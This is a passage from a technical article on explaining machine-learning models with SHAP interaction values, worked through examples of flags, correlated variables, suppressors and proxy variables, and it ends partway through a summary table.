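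The original algorithm uses the path-dependent mode, so its results can depend on the order of splits when variables are correlated. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues) credits Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci with a 2023 version for interventional SHAP.

### A variable with no main effect

The documentation for SHAP includes a notebook with a useful test case:

$$y = 2x_0 - 3x_1 + 2x_1x_2.$$

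The three variables are independent and take the values −0.5 and +0.5 equally often, apart from a tiny offset. The dataset has 2,000 rows and two more columns, $x_3$ and $x_4$, that don't affect the outcome. A single XGBoost tree fits the formula almost exactly, while a linear regression gives $x_2$ a coefficient of zero.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ | Contrast of $x_1$ | Contrast of $x_2$ |
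|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.25 | +0.25 | −2 | +1 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.75 | −0.25 | −4 | +1 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.25 | −0.25 | −2 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.75 | +0.25 | −4 | −1 |

All of $x_2$'s SHAP value comes from its interaction with $x_1$. In the notebook's printed matrix for the first row of data, the main effect of $x_2$ is 0 and its interaction value with $x_1$ is 0.25. The closing text wrongly lists feature 3 as the variable that interacts with $x_2$. The matrix has a zero for that pair, and $x_3$ doesn't appear in the formula.

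The interaction reverses the effect of $x_2$ but not that of $x_1$. Raising $x_2$ adds 1 or subtracts 1, depending on $x_1$, but raising $x_1$ always lowers the outcome, by 2 or by 4. The interaction value is the same size for both, 0.25, but the main effect of $x_2$ is zero, while that of $x_1$ is 1.5 in size, too large for the interaction to outweigh. A large interaction value therefore identifies a partner worth checking, but the analyst must compare it with the flag's own main effect to tell whether the flag's effect reverses.

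### Sex and age in the mortality study

In the US mortality model described earlier, sex ranked second of 79 variables, after age. Men's predicted log-hazard was about 0.6 higher than women's, which corresponds to a death rate about 1.8 times as high, or to being about seven years older. But the SHAP values for sex varied among men and among women, so sex had to interact with at least one other variable.

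Lundberg and colleagues plotted the flag's interaction values with age and found that the gap peaks near 60. They suggest that deaths from heart disease among men around that age may explain the peak.

This is an interaction without a reversal. Interaction values are measured from the average effect, so if the gap is wider than average at 60, it must be narrower at other ages, where a man's interaction value will be negative. A plot of interaction values alone can look like a reversal when the effect only varies in strength. If half the participants were men and sex interacted only with age, a man's main effect would be about +0.3. His interaction value would then have to fall below −0.15 before being male lowered his predicted risk.

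Lundberg and colleagues concluded from the beeswarm plot that being male always raises the predicted risk. Separated colours alone can't prove this, as we saw with $2s + 3st + u$, but the size of the main effect makes a reversal less likely. Comparing two predictions for each person, one with the flag set to male and one with it set to female, would settle this.

The same model shows how to find a partner for a numeric variable. Among people with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the SHAP value of blood pressure ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. Colouring the dots by age explained most of the spread, because the model treats high blood pressure as more serious in younger people. But colour can only suggest a partner, because age is also associated with other variables. The interaction values confirmed that age was the main source of the spread.

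### How correlation blurs the split

Main effects and interactions separate cleanly when the variables are independent. Suppose instead that $f = st$, where $s$ and $t$ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and have a correlation of 0.6. They then agree in 80% of cases, so the average output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Interventional SHAP draws $t$ independently of $s$, so $t$ averages 0 and the expected output given only $s$ is $s \times 0 = 0$. Conditional SHAP uses the fact that $t$ averages $0.6s$ among cases with the same $s$. The expected output is then $s \times 0.6s = 0.6$, because $s^2$ is always 1. The same values result when only $t$ is known.

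| Known variables | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $s$ only | 0 | 0.6 |
| $t$ only | 0 | 0.6 |
| both | $st$ | $st$ |

Averaging the flag's contribution over the two orders gives

$$\phi_s^{\text{int}} = \tfrac12(0 - 0.6) + \tfrac12(st - 0) = \frac{st - 0.6}{2},$$

$$\phi_s^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac12(0.6 - 0.6) + \tfrac12(st - 0.6) = \frac{st - 0.6}{2}.$$

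The SHAP values are identical under interventional and conditional SHAP, but they split differently into main effects and interaction values. With two variables, the main effect of $s$ is the change when $s$ becomes known first, which is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 under interventional SHAP and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 under conditional SHAP. The rest of the SHAP value of $s$ is its interaction value.

| Case | SHAP value of $s$ | Interventional: main effect | Interventional: interaction | Conditional: main effect | Conditional: interaction |
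|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = t$ (80%) | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.8 | 0 | +0.2 |
| $s \neq t$ (20%) | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

The interventional main effect is −0.6 for every member and non-member. It arises because $s$ and $t$ usually agree in the real data, but agree only half the time once interventional SHAP draws $t$ separately. An analyst who averaged the absolute main effects would get 0.6 and might conclude that the flag has a substantial effect of its own. The analyst can avoid this mistake by subtracting the non-members' main effect from the members'. In a model with only pairwise interactions, this difference equals the flag's average contrast, which is zero here.

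Conditional SHAP happens to give the expected main effect in this example, but it can produce an interaction that the model doesn't contain. In the original night-work example, where the model ignores the agency flag, an agency worker on nights has a conditional interaction value of (10 − 8 − 10 + 5)/2 = −1.5. The value is negative because the flag and the shift carry some of the same information. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that interventional SHAP recovers the separate effects in a model without interactions, however strongly the variables depend on one another. Its interaction values for such a model are all zero, so it is the better choice for finding which variables the flag interacts with.

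When the model does contain an interaction, the methods can even give it different signs. The next table shows the agency flag's values for one agency worker on nights, using the earlier model in which absence rises by 10 days for agency staff on nights and for nobody else.

| Method | SHAP value | Main effect | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Conditional | 3 | 4 | −1 |
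| Path-dependent, contract split first | 4.5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| Path-dependent, shift split first | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

Conditional SHAP gives agency status and night work an interaction value of −1, although a reader would expect a positive value because the model adds days only when the two occur together. The value is negative because agency workers are already likely to work nights, so learning both facts adds less to the prediction than the sum of the changes from learning each one separately.

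### Functional ANOVA and larger groups

Functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, provides a fuller account of these parts. It writes the model as a sum of components, one for every set of variables:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f_S(x_S), \qquad f_S(x_S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

The component for the empty set is the average prediction. A component for one variable is its effect alone, and a component for several is what they add together beyond the effects of all smaller groups. The SHAP value is then

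$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|},$$

so each variable gets an equal share of every component it belongs to. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) develops this connection between SHAP and functional ANOVA.

When variables are independent, the components are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the predictions. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) points out that this interpretation fails when variables are dependent, even though the equal division still works as arithmetic. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) uses a generalised decomposition for dependent categorical variables such as flags. The Shapley values derived from it match ordinary SHAP values when the variables are independent.

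Pairwise interaction values can mislead if three or more variables interact. In $3stw + u$, with independent variables that are equally often +1 and −1, $s$, $t$ and $w$ interact only as a group of three. The flag $s$ has a SHAP value of $stw$. SHAP interaction values include only main effects and pairs, so they give $s$ an interaction value of $0.75stw$ with each of $t$ and $w$. The remainder, $stw - 1.5stw = -0.5stw$, appears as the main effect of $s$, although $s$ has none.

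That main effect changes sign among members, although a true main effect depends only on the flag's own value. If a plot of the flag's main effects shows more than one value for members, the model probably contains interactions among three or more variables. The pairwise values are still useful for finding the flag's partners, because $t$ and $w$, which GADGET would miss, both stand out.

Bordt and von Luxburg extended the method to larger groups with n-Shapley values, where $n$ is the size of the largest group that gets its own value. Setting $n = 1$ gives SHAP values, $n = 2$ gives SHAP interaction values, and setting $n$ to the number of variables gives every component. With $n = 3$, the values for the model above include one three-way term, $3stw$, and no spurious main effects or pairs.

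Two other indices, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, also produce values that add up to the prediction. Faith-Shap uses weighted least squares to choose the values that best approximate the value function. The indices differ in how they distribute interactions that involve more variables than the chosen limit. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) tabulates the shares, and the shares for a limit of two variables are below.

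| Index | Three-way interaction: each variable | Three-way interaction: each pair | Four-way interaction: each variable | Four-way interaction: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

Each pair's share here covers both variables. Shapley–Taylor never adds part of a larger interaction to a main effect, which makes its main effects easier to interpret. The choice of index may matter little in practice. nshap's *Interaction Indices for a Gradient Boosted Tree*, a software example that explains one person's predicted income, produces almost identical plots from all three indices when interactions are limited to three variables. Without a limit, the indices agree exactly. The full calculation took about four minutes for that one person, with only eight variables.

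Muschalik and colleagues' TreeSHAP-IQ algorithm makes larger groups practical for tree models by computing exact values in a single pass through each tree. In one prediction from a California house-price model, latitude had a positive SHAP value, but the pairwise values showed that most of it came from an interaction with longitude. The model was responding to the exact location, so "further north means more expensive" would have been a poor explanation. TreeSHAP-IQ uses the path-dependent mode, so the earlier warning about correlated variables also applies.

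### Whether partners deserve equal shares

The equal split has critics. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) uses the model $x_1x_2^2 + x_3$, with all three variables moving from 0 to 1. SHAP gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ half each of the 1-point interaction. The alternative is to move both variables from 0 to 1 at the same speed and add up the change due to each along the way. At position $\tau$, the output rises at a rate of $\tau^2$ for $x_1$ and $2\tau^2$ for $x_2$, so the shares are

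$$\int_0^1 \tau^2\,d\tau = \tfrac13 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 2\tau^2\,d\tau = \tfrac23.$$

*Aumann-SHAP* treats these shares as the ground truth and the equal split as biased. But the shares depend on the assumption that both variables move together in a straight line, and a different path would give different shares. The objection to the equal split is also weak for flags, which have no values between 0 and 1. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were both flags, $x_1x_2^2$ would be the same model as $x_1x_2$, so there would be no reason to give either variable more credit. In any case, the choice of split doesn't affect the contrast.

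### Estimating interactions in other models

Models that aren't built from trees, such as neural networks, need a different approach. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) propose ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. The "proxy" here is a surrogate model that approximates the value function, not a proxy variable such as an agency flag that stands in for night work.

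ProxySHAP samples sets of known variables and evaluates $v$ for each set. It then trains boosted trees to predict $v$ from which variables are known and computes the trees' interaction values exactly. Since the trees won't match $v$ perfectly, ProxySHAP can also estimate the interactions in their errors and add them as a correction.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the previous best methods, which were ProxySPEX for small numbers of evaluations and KernelSHAP-IQ for large ones. But the variance of the correction grows quickly with the number of variables and the size of the interacting groups, so it can add more error from noise than it removes from bias. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 variables. Analysts with a larger neural network would usually do better with the surrogate alone, unless they can run a very large number of evaluations.

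### Checking whether an additive model fits as well

Before searching for variables that interact with the flag, an analyst can check whether the data require interactions at all. Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds the results. If this model is as accurate as the original, SHAP values are generally a fair summary of how the variables affect predictions. If it is clearly less accurate, single-variable SHAP values are probably hiding interactions.

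| Task | Original model | Additive model | Additive model plus interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire, error as share of variance | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species on a plot of land, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

The original models were neural networks. For bicycle hire, 20 interactions among two or three variables were enough to close the gap, including the familiar one between the hour of the day and whether it was a working day. The bird model needed interactions that even the best of its simpler versions couldn't represent, although better training might have narrowed the gap.

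This check covers the model as a whole, so it can miss a reversal in a small group. Suppose agency staff are 5% of the workforce, and agency status adds 4 days of absence at one plant and subtracts 4 at another of the same size. An additive model misses this interaction, which accounts for 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 0.76 of the variance in absence. If absence has a standard deviation of 10 days, its variance is 100, so leaving out the interaction lowers the share of variance explained by less than one percentage point. The additive model would pass the check but give the wrong direction for agency workers at one of the plants.

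Enouen and Liu use another small model, $f = x + xy$, to show how correlation can hide an interaction. Both variables are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$. Using conditional expectations, they find the interaction component

$$f_{xy} = xy - \rho y - \rho x^2 - \rho y^2 + \rho.$$

The SHAP value of $y$ combines its own component with half of this one:

$$\phi_y = \frac{\rho y}{2} + \frac{xy}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(y^2 - x^2 - 1\bigr).$$

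If the variables are independent, only $xy/2$ remains. With correlation, $y$ also gets credit for what it reveals about $x$.

The covariance between the interaction component and the model's output is $1 - 4\rho^2$. It is 1 for independent variables, 0.64 at a correlation of 0.3, zero at 0.5 and −0.96 at 0.7. Only the amount of information the two variables share differs between these cases. The model stays the same, and the effect of $y$ always reverses when $x$ changes sign. Enouen and Liu call an interaction synergistic when this covariance is positive and redundant when it is negative. An analyst who ranked partners by their share of explained variance could therefore overlook $x$ at a correlation of 0.5, where the share is zero.

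### Ranking candidate partners

To find which variables interact with the flag, the analyst should first set aside some cases that the model hasn't trained on. The analyst can use part of them to look for interactions and the rest to confirm the result.

For a tree model, the analyst ranks the other variables by their average absolute interaction value with the flag. If a candidate such as contract type occupies several one-hot columns, the analyst should add up their interaction values before taking absolute values, as with SHAP values. Strongly correlated candidates should stay on the list together, because the model may use any of them to represent the same context.

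The analyst can instead write a function that returns the contrast $f(1, x) - f(0, x)$ and apply ordinary interventional SHAP to it, which works with any model. Variables with a large mean absolute SHAP value change the flag's effect. In $3st + u$, switching the flag from −1 to +1 changes the output by $6t$, so $t$ gets all the credit. This method ranks members in the same order as SHAP interaction values if the flag is independent of the other variables. Otherwise, explaining the contrast has an advantage, because the subtraction removes everything that doesn't depend on the flag. In the correlated example $f = st$, the contrast is $2t$ whatever the correlation, so the −0.6 never appears.

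Friedman's H-statistic is another check for interactions. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* explains that it measures how much of the variance in two variables' joint partial dependence remains after accounting for each variable's own partial dependence. In the SHAP notebook, $x_2$ acts entirely through its interaction with $x_1$, but the statistic for the pair is only 10% because the strong main effect of $x_1$ accounts for most of the variance. The statistic also misses the interaction in $3stw + u$, because the joint partial dependence of any two of $s$, $t$ and $w$ is flat. A low value is therefore weak evidence that two variables don't interact.

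For each of the top few candidates, the analyst should tabulate the average prediction with the flag on and off at each level of that candidate. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* notes that Shapley interaction indices can't distinguish two variables that substitute for each other from one variable that cancels another's effect. Suppose one model adds 6 days of absence for anyone who comes from an agency, works nights, or both. Another adds 6 days for agency staff on day shifts and none for anyone else. The interaction values are the same in both models, and in both the agency flag adds 6 days of absence for day workers and none for night workers. But the four averages show that night work adds 6 days for permanent staff in the first model and none in the second.

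### Confirming a partner on held-out data

If an analyst tests 40 variables at the 5% level and none of them really interacts with the flag, an average of two will still appear to interact with it. Choosing the best three on the search data and testing only those on the remaining cases, at the same level, cuts the expected number of false findings to 0.15.

The analyst should fix the grouping, including any cut-off for a numeric partner, before looking at the held-out cases. Those cases support a reversal in the model if the average contrast has opposite signs in the groups and grouping removes most of the variance in the contrasts. If the signs differ but much of the variance remains, the flag probably has another partner, and the analyst can repeat the search within each group.

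These tests confirm how the model behaves, but the model may have learned a reversal from noise. To check this, the analyst can compare the actual outcomes of members and non-members in each group. Suppose the held-out data includes 100 agency and 100 permanent workers at each of two plants, and absence has a standard deviation of 10 days. Each of the four averages then has a standard error of 1 day, and the difference between the two plants' gaps has a standard error of 2 days. If the gap is +6 days at one plant and −6 at the other, the 12-day difference is six standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. A difference of 3 days is only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be noise.

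The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With only 10 agency workers at each plant, it rises to 4.7 days, and adding more permanent staff could not bring it below about 4.5. The analyst may then need to pool several years of data or report that the reversal remains unconfirmed.

Actual outcomes can also legitimately differ from the contrasts, because a contrast holds the other variables fixed, while agency and permanent workers may differ in age, job or hours. Refitting a simpler model that includes the proposed interaction can adjust for these differences if the data records them. It can't adjust for unrecorded variables, such as the night rota in the two-plant example. There, the plant passes every test for an interaction with the flag, although the shifts explain the whole pattern.

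## Checking whether the flag stands in for something else

After confirming a flag's effect, an analyst still has to check whether the flag causes it or only stands in for something else. At the two plants, the flag stood in for the night rota.

A model can rely on a proxy for three reasons. The data may lack the variable that drives the outcome. The data may include that variable, but the proxy may summarise it and other drivers in a single column. Or the proxy may contain no information about the outcome and only correct an error in another variable.

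### A driver that nobody recorded

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained an XGBoost model to predict which of them would renew. The model had eight variables: discount, advertising spend, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, interactions with the company and the state of the regional economy. They left out two variables that also shaped the data: how much customers needed the product and how many bugs they had encountered.

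Discount, ad spend and bugs reported topped the SHAP ranking. According to the SHAP values, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts were less likely to. But the data were simulated, so the true effects are known. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely, and a discount makes it slightly more likely.

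The hidden need for the product explains both errors. In the simulation's code, a one-standard-deviation increase in need adds about 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal, while each bug encountered subtracts less than 0.02. Customers with a greater need use the product more, run into more bugs and report a larger share of them, so a high number of bug reports is mainly a sign of high need. A large discount is a sign of low need, because sales staff offer the largest ones to customers who seem likely to leave. Even the maximum discount of 50% adds only 0.175 to the log-odds, far too little to offset the low need that prompted it.

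The finance department could still use this model to forecast revenue, because the associations are real. But a manager who cut discounts because of their negative SHAP values would lose a few customers.

### One column for several drivers

Ad spend ranked second and was positively associated with renewal, although its true effect is zero. In this case the model did have the real drivers. The simulated company sets ad spend at 90–99% of the customer's monthly usage, which is measured from 0 to 1, and adds 1 or 2 if the last upgrade was recent. Heavy use and a recent upgrade both make renewal more likely, so ad spend carries much of the information in the usage and upgrade columns.

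XGBoost penalises complexity, so it favours one column over two when both options predict about equally well. The trees in this model were also only two splits deep, which probably favoured a combined column even more. Dillon and colleagues point out that this mistake is harder to notice than the one about bugs, because readers already expect advertising to work.

They checked ad spend with double machine learning, a method for estimating causal effects. One model predicts the variable of interest from possible confounders, variables that may influence both it and the outcome. Another model predicts the outcome from the same confounders. The analyst then subtracts each prediction from the actual value and tests whether the two sets of differences are related.

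The night-work example shows why this works. Among night workers, 80% come from an agency, so the leftover part of the agency flag is 0.2 for an agency worker on nights and −0.8 for a permanent one. Both have the 10 days of absence that their shift predicts, so their leftover absence is 0. Leftover absence is also 0 on day shifts, so the estimated effect of agency status is zero. If the employer had no record of shifts, agency staff would have a leftover flag of 0.5 and an average leftover absence of 3 days, while permanent staff would have −0.5 and −3 days. The estimated effect would then be 6 days.

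Double machine learning, controlling for the other seven variables, gave a p-value of 0.85 for ad spend, so there was no evidence of an effect. For the discount, the same method wrongly estimated a large negative effect because the controls didn't include the customer's need for the product. The true effect is small and positive. Double machine learning can separate a proxy from drivers in the data, but it can't adjust for a driver that nobody recorded.

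Controlling for too much can also mislead. In the simulation's code, each sales call adds about 0.27 to the log-odds of renewal, but only 0.035 of that is direct. The rest comes mainly from a greater perceived need for the product and from more interactions with the company. Controlling for those interactions would hide part of the calls' effect. If agency contracts cause people to work nights, controlling for shift hides the 6 days of absence that the contracts add this way.

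Dillon and colleagues consider it safer to control for a variable when the analyst doesn't know which variable came first, because leaving out a confounder tends to produce false effects, while controlling for a consequence tends to hide real effects or split them between variables. That default is sensible for a company deciding where to spend money, but less suitable for an employer that wants to know whether its contracts are making people ill.

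### A flag that corrects a measurement

A proxy can rank high even if it has no association with the outcome. Suppose that an outcome $y$ is equally likely to be 10 or 14, and that a device at each clinical site measures it. At half the sites, which have the flag $h = 1$, the device reads 4 too high. The model receives the reading $m = y + 4h$ and the flag. The best model is

$$f = m - 4h,$$

which recovers $y$ exactly.

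| Outcome $y$ | Flag $h$ | Reading $m$ | Interventional SHAP, reading | Interventional SHAP, flag | Conditional SHAP, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| 10 | 1 | 14 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 14 | 1 | 18 | +4 | −2 | 0 |

The flag's mean absolute SHAP is 2, the same as the reading's, although the outcome averages 12 at both kinds of site. Under conditional SHAP, the flag's mean absolute value falls to 0.5. It stays above zero because a reading of 14 could mean an outcome of 10 or 14, depending on the flag.

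The flag's contrast is −4 in every case, so it would pass all the checks for a consistent direction. But it would be wrong to conclude that outcomes are lower at the flagged sites, because the contrast holds the reading fixed. If a patient actually moved to a flagged site, the reading would rise by 4, the model would subtract 4, and the prediction would stay the same.

Statisticians call a variable like $h$ a suppressor. By the classical definition in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, a suppressor has no correlation with the outcome but improves a regression's fit when the analyst adds it. The formula for a regression with two predictors explains how this happens. If the second predictor is uncorrelated with the outcome, its standardised coefficient is

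$$\beta_2 = \frac{-r_{12}\,r_{y1}}{1 - r_{12}^2},$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the predictors and $r_{y1}$ is the correlation between the outcome and the first predictor. The coefficient is zero only if one of these correlations is zero. In the site example, both are about 0.71, so $\beta_2 = -0.5/0.5 = -1$. One standard deviation of the flag, 0.5, therefore lowers the prediction by one standard deviation of the outcome, 2, which gives −4 for the whole flag.

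*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model adjusts each reading for the patient's age. Age then appears important although it has no association with the disease.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived exact SHAP values for a problem of this kind, in which one variable contains the signal plus noise and the other, the suppressor, contains only noise that has correlation $c$ with the noise in the first. Both interventional and conditional SHAP give the suppressor credit whenever $c$ isn't zero. In the best linear model, the suppressor's weight is $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the informative variable's, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard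 deviations of the noise in the informative variable and the suppressor. If $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude.

A SHAP ranking is less distorted than the weights, because mean absolute SHAP also depends on how much each variable varies. If $s_1 = 3$ in that example, the suppressor's bar is about three quarters as long as the informative variable's. The suppressor's bar cannot be the longer one in this two-variable problem, but in a larger model a suppressor could easily outrank other variables that carry information. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, had 64 variables, and most of the explanation methods it tested highlighted suppressors.

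Some published models also include site variables. In *Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models*, Winter, Goltermann and colleagues (2021) criticised a study that used brain scans to identify adults who were maltreated as children. They argued that because the model also included scanning site, age, gender, socioeconomic status and psychiatric symptoms, its weights gave no information about the unique association between brain structure and maltreatment.

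Haufe and colleagues want explanation methods to assign importance only to variables statistically associated with the outcome. SHAP doesn't meet this requirement, but the requirement isn't appropriate for every question. An engineer who asks whether the model needs the site flag should be told yes, because the predictions would be worse without it. The requirement makes sense for a scientist who wants to know which variables are related to the outcome, and people often read SHAP rankings as an answer to that question.

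A lack of association also doesn't prove that a variable has no effect. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) describes an exam in which doing the homework adds 4 points and attending a review session adds 2. Half the students do the homework and half attend the session, but only 25% of those who attend did the homework, compared with 75% of those who don't. The average score is the same for students who attend (4 × 0.25 + 2 = 3) and students who don't (4 × 0.75 = 3), even though the session raises the score of everyone who attends.

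The site flag and the review session have the same statistical pattern, so we can tell them apart only by knowing how the data arose. Martin and Haufe trace suppression to variables that both the outcome and the suppressor influence, such as the device's reading. In one of their simulations, people with a high body mass index have a higher risk of diabetes, but conditional SHAP gives a high index a negative value once the model also includes two measures of blood sugar.

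### A proxy for one half of an interaction

A flag can also stand in for a variable whose effect reverses. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, give a compact example:

$$Y = ZW + \text{noise}.$$

$Z$ and $W$ are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. $Q$ doesn't affect $Y$, but it is a proxy for $Z$, and their correlation here is 0.8. The original example uses normally distributed variables, but the results are the same for flags coded −1 and +1, in which case $Q$ and $Z$ agree 90% of the time. For the employer, $Z$ could be night work, $W$ the plant and $Q$ the agency flag, with night work raising absence at one plant and lowering it at the other.

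Yasenov and Adams-Cohen measure the value of a set of variables by how much of the outcome's variance the best prediction from that set explains:

$$v(S) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[Y \mid X_S]\bigr).$$

No variable explains any variance alone. With only $Z$, the prediction has to average over $W$, so it is always 0. With $Z$ and $W$, the prediction is $ZW$, which has a variance of 1. With $Q$ and $W$, the best guess for $Z$ is $0.8Q$, so the prediction is $0.8QW$, which has a variance of 0.64. $Z$ and $Q$ without $W$ explain nothing, and all three variables explain a variance of 1, the same as $Z$ and $W$.

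The Shapley formula for three variables gives a weight of 1/3 to joining first, 1/6 to joining after each one of the others and 1/3 to joining last. Leaving out the terms that are zero,

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_Z &= \tfrac16(1 - 0) + \tfrac13(1 - 0.64) = 0.29,\\
\phi_W &= \tfrac16(1 - 0) + \tfrac16(0.64 - 0) + \tfrac13(1 - 0) = 0.61,\\
\phi_Q &= \tfrac16(0.64 - 0) = 0.11.
\end{aligned}$$

The shares add up to 1 before rounding. If the data lack $Z$, then $Q$ and $W$ split the 0.64 into 0.32 each, although neither predicts $Y$ on its own.

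These are shares of the variance explained across a population, while SHAP values divide up individual predictions. For the model $f = ZW$, interventional SHAP ranks $Z$ and $W$ equally and assigns $Q$ a value of zero.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish four definitions of importance, which disagree even in this small example.

| Definition | What it measures | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ | $Q$ if the data lack $Z$ |
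|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Whether the best prediction requires the variable | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Marginal | Variance explained by the variable alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | Variance added after all the others | 0.36 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Shapley | Average variance added over all orders | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

An analyst who screened variables one at a time would discard all three. An analyst who checked what each variable adds to the rest would dismiss $Q$ if the data included $Z$, but would rate $Q$ as highly as $W$ if the data didn't include $Z$.

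For flags, the best model without $Z$ has a contrast for $Q$ of +1.6 in one context and −1.6 in the other. If the employer adds night work to the data, the reversal appears in the effect of night work instead of the agency flag. In the earlier two-plant example, adding night work would remove the reversal, because nights raised absence at both plants and only the rota differed. Refitting with the suspected driver therefore shows whether the driver's effect reverses or only its link with the flag does.

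Explained variance alone can't distinguish interactions from correlation. König and colleagues compare two datasets with normally distributed variables. In the first, $Y = X_1 + X_2$ and the variables are independent. In the second, $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$ and the variables have a correlation of 0.5. In both, each variable explains half the variance by itself and the two together explain all of it, because in the second dataset the gain from the interaction exactly offsets the overlap from the correlation. To distinguish the two effects, König and colleagues use a version of the additive-model check that rules out only interactions between the variables of interest and the rest.

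When this method was applied to 6,496 wines with quality ratings, residual sugar predicted little alone but became useful alongside density. Sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, so each obscures the other's effect unless the model includes both. Citric acidity was among the best single predictors but added almost nothing when combined with the other variables.

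### Predicting the flag

To find out whether the agency flag is a proxy, the employer's analyst can start by training a model to predict the flag from the other variables and testing it on held-out workers. Before training, the analyst should remove any columns that determine the flag by definition, such as the other one-hot columns for contract type. Accuracy is a poor measure when few workers come from an agency. If 5% do, a model that always predicts "not agency" is right 95% of the time. The share of the flag's variance that the model explains is more informative.

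In the night-work example, the shift explains 36% of the flag's variance. The variables that contribute most to predicting the flag are the first candidates for the real driver. SHAP's bar plot can also help identify candidates by clustering variables that carry the same information about the outcome. In the retention simulation, it clustered ad spend with monthly usage and the last upgrade.

If the other variables can't predict the flag, it isn't a substitute for any of them, but it may still stand in for something outside the data. In the simulation, discount and bugs reported were fairly independent of the other recorded variables, yet both had misleading SHAP values. Dillon and colleagues imagine people in the business supplying the explanation, so the analyst should also ask those who assign the contracts, discounts or sites how they decide.

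### Adding the suspected drivers

The next step is to add the suspected drivers to the data, refit the model and recalculate the flag's contrasts. In the night-work example, the contrast falls from 6 days to 0.

In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) show the same thing with real credit data. In models with only one variable, the percentage of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance was a statistically significant predictor of default. As the researchers added other variables, the range of plausible values for its importance came to include zero, while an external estimate of the borrower's risk remained significant.

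A contrast that shrinks but doesn't disappear is harder to interpret. Suppose the employer's shift records are wrong for 10% of workers, regardless of contract. Among people recorded as working nights, 97% of agency staff and 69% of permanent staff actually do. The best model still predicts 2.8 more days of absence for agency staff, and the gap is the same among people recorded as working days. More than 40% of the original contrast remains, although agency status has no effect. The analyst should find out how accurately the data record the driver before treating what remains as the flag's own effect.

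Refitting can also fail when the driver was already in the model. The retention model included monthly usage and the last upgrade but still relied on ad spend. When this happens, the analyst can use double machine learning or compare matched cases.

If nobody recorded the driver, a method from Donnelly and colleagues can still put bounds on a variable's importance. The analyst chooses the largest error that a model of the recorded variables could have while still being correct for some value of the missing ones. The method then reports the range of the variable's importance across all models within that limit, with an allowance for sampling error. The bounds are only as reliable as the limit, which the analyst can't determine from the data.

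### Comparing matched cases

Matching compares the actual outcomes of members and non-members who have the same values of the suspected drivers. In the night-work example, the 6-day gap disappears among workers on the same shift. This comparison doesn't depend on which of several overlapping columns the model used. With many drivers, exact matches become scarce, so the analyst can instead use the model from the first check to match members and non-members with similar predicted chances of being in the group.

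Matching on some variables can create a gap that doesn't exist among patients as a whole. In the site example, matching on the reading creates a 4-point gap, because patients with a reading of 14 have an outcome of 10 at flagged sites and 14 elsewhere.

| Example | Gap in actual outcomes | Flag's contrast in the first model | Gap among matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency flag, shift missing from the model | +6 | +6 | 0, matched on shift |
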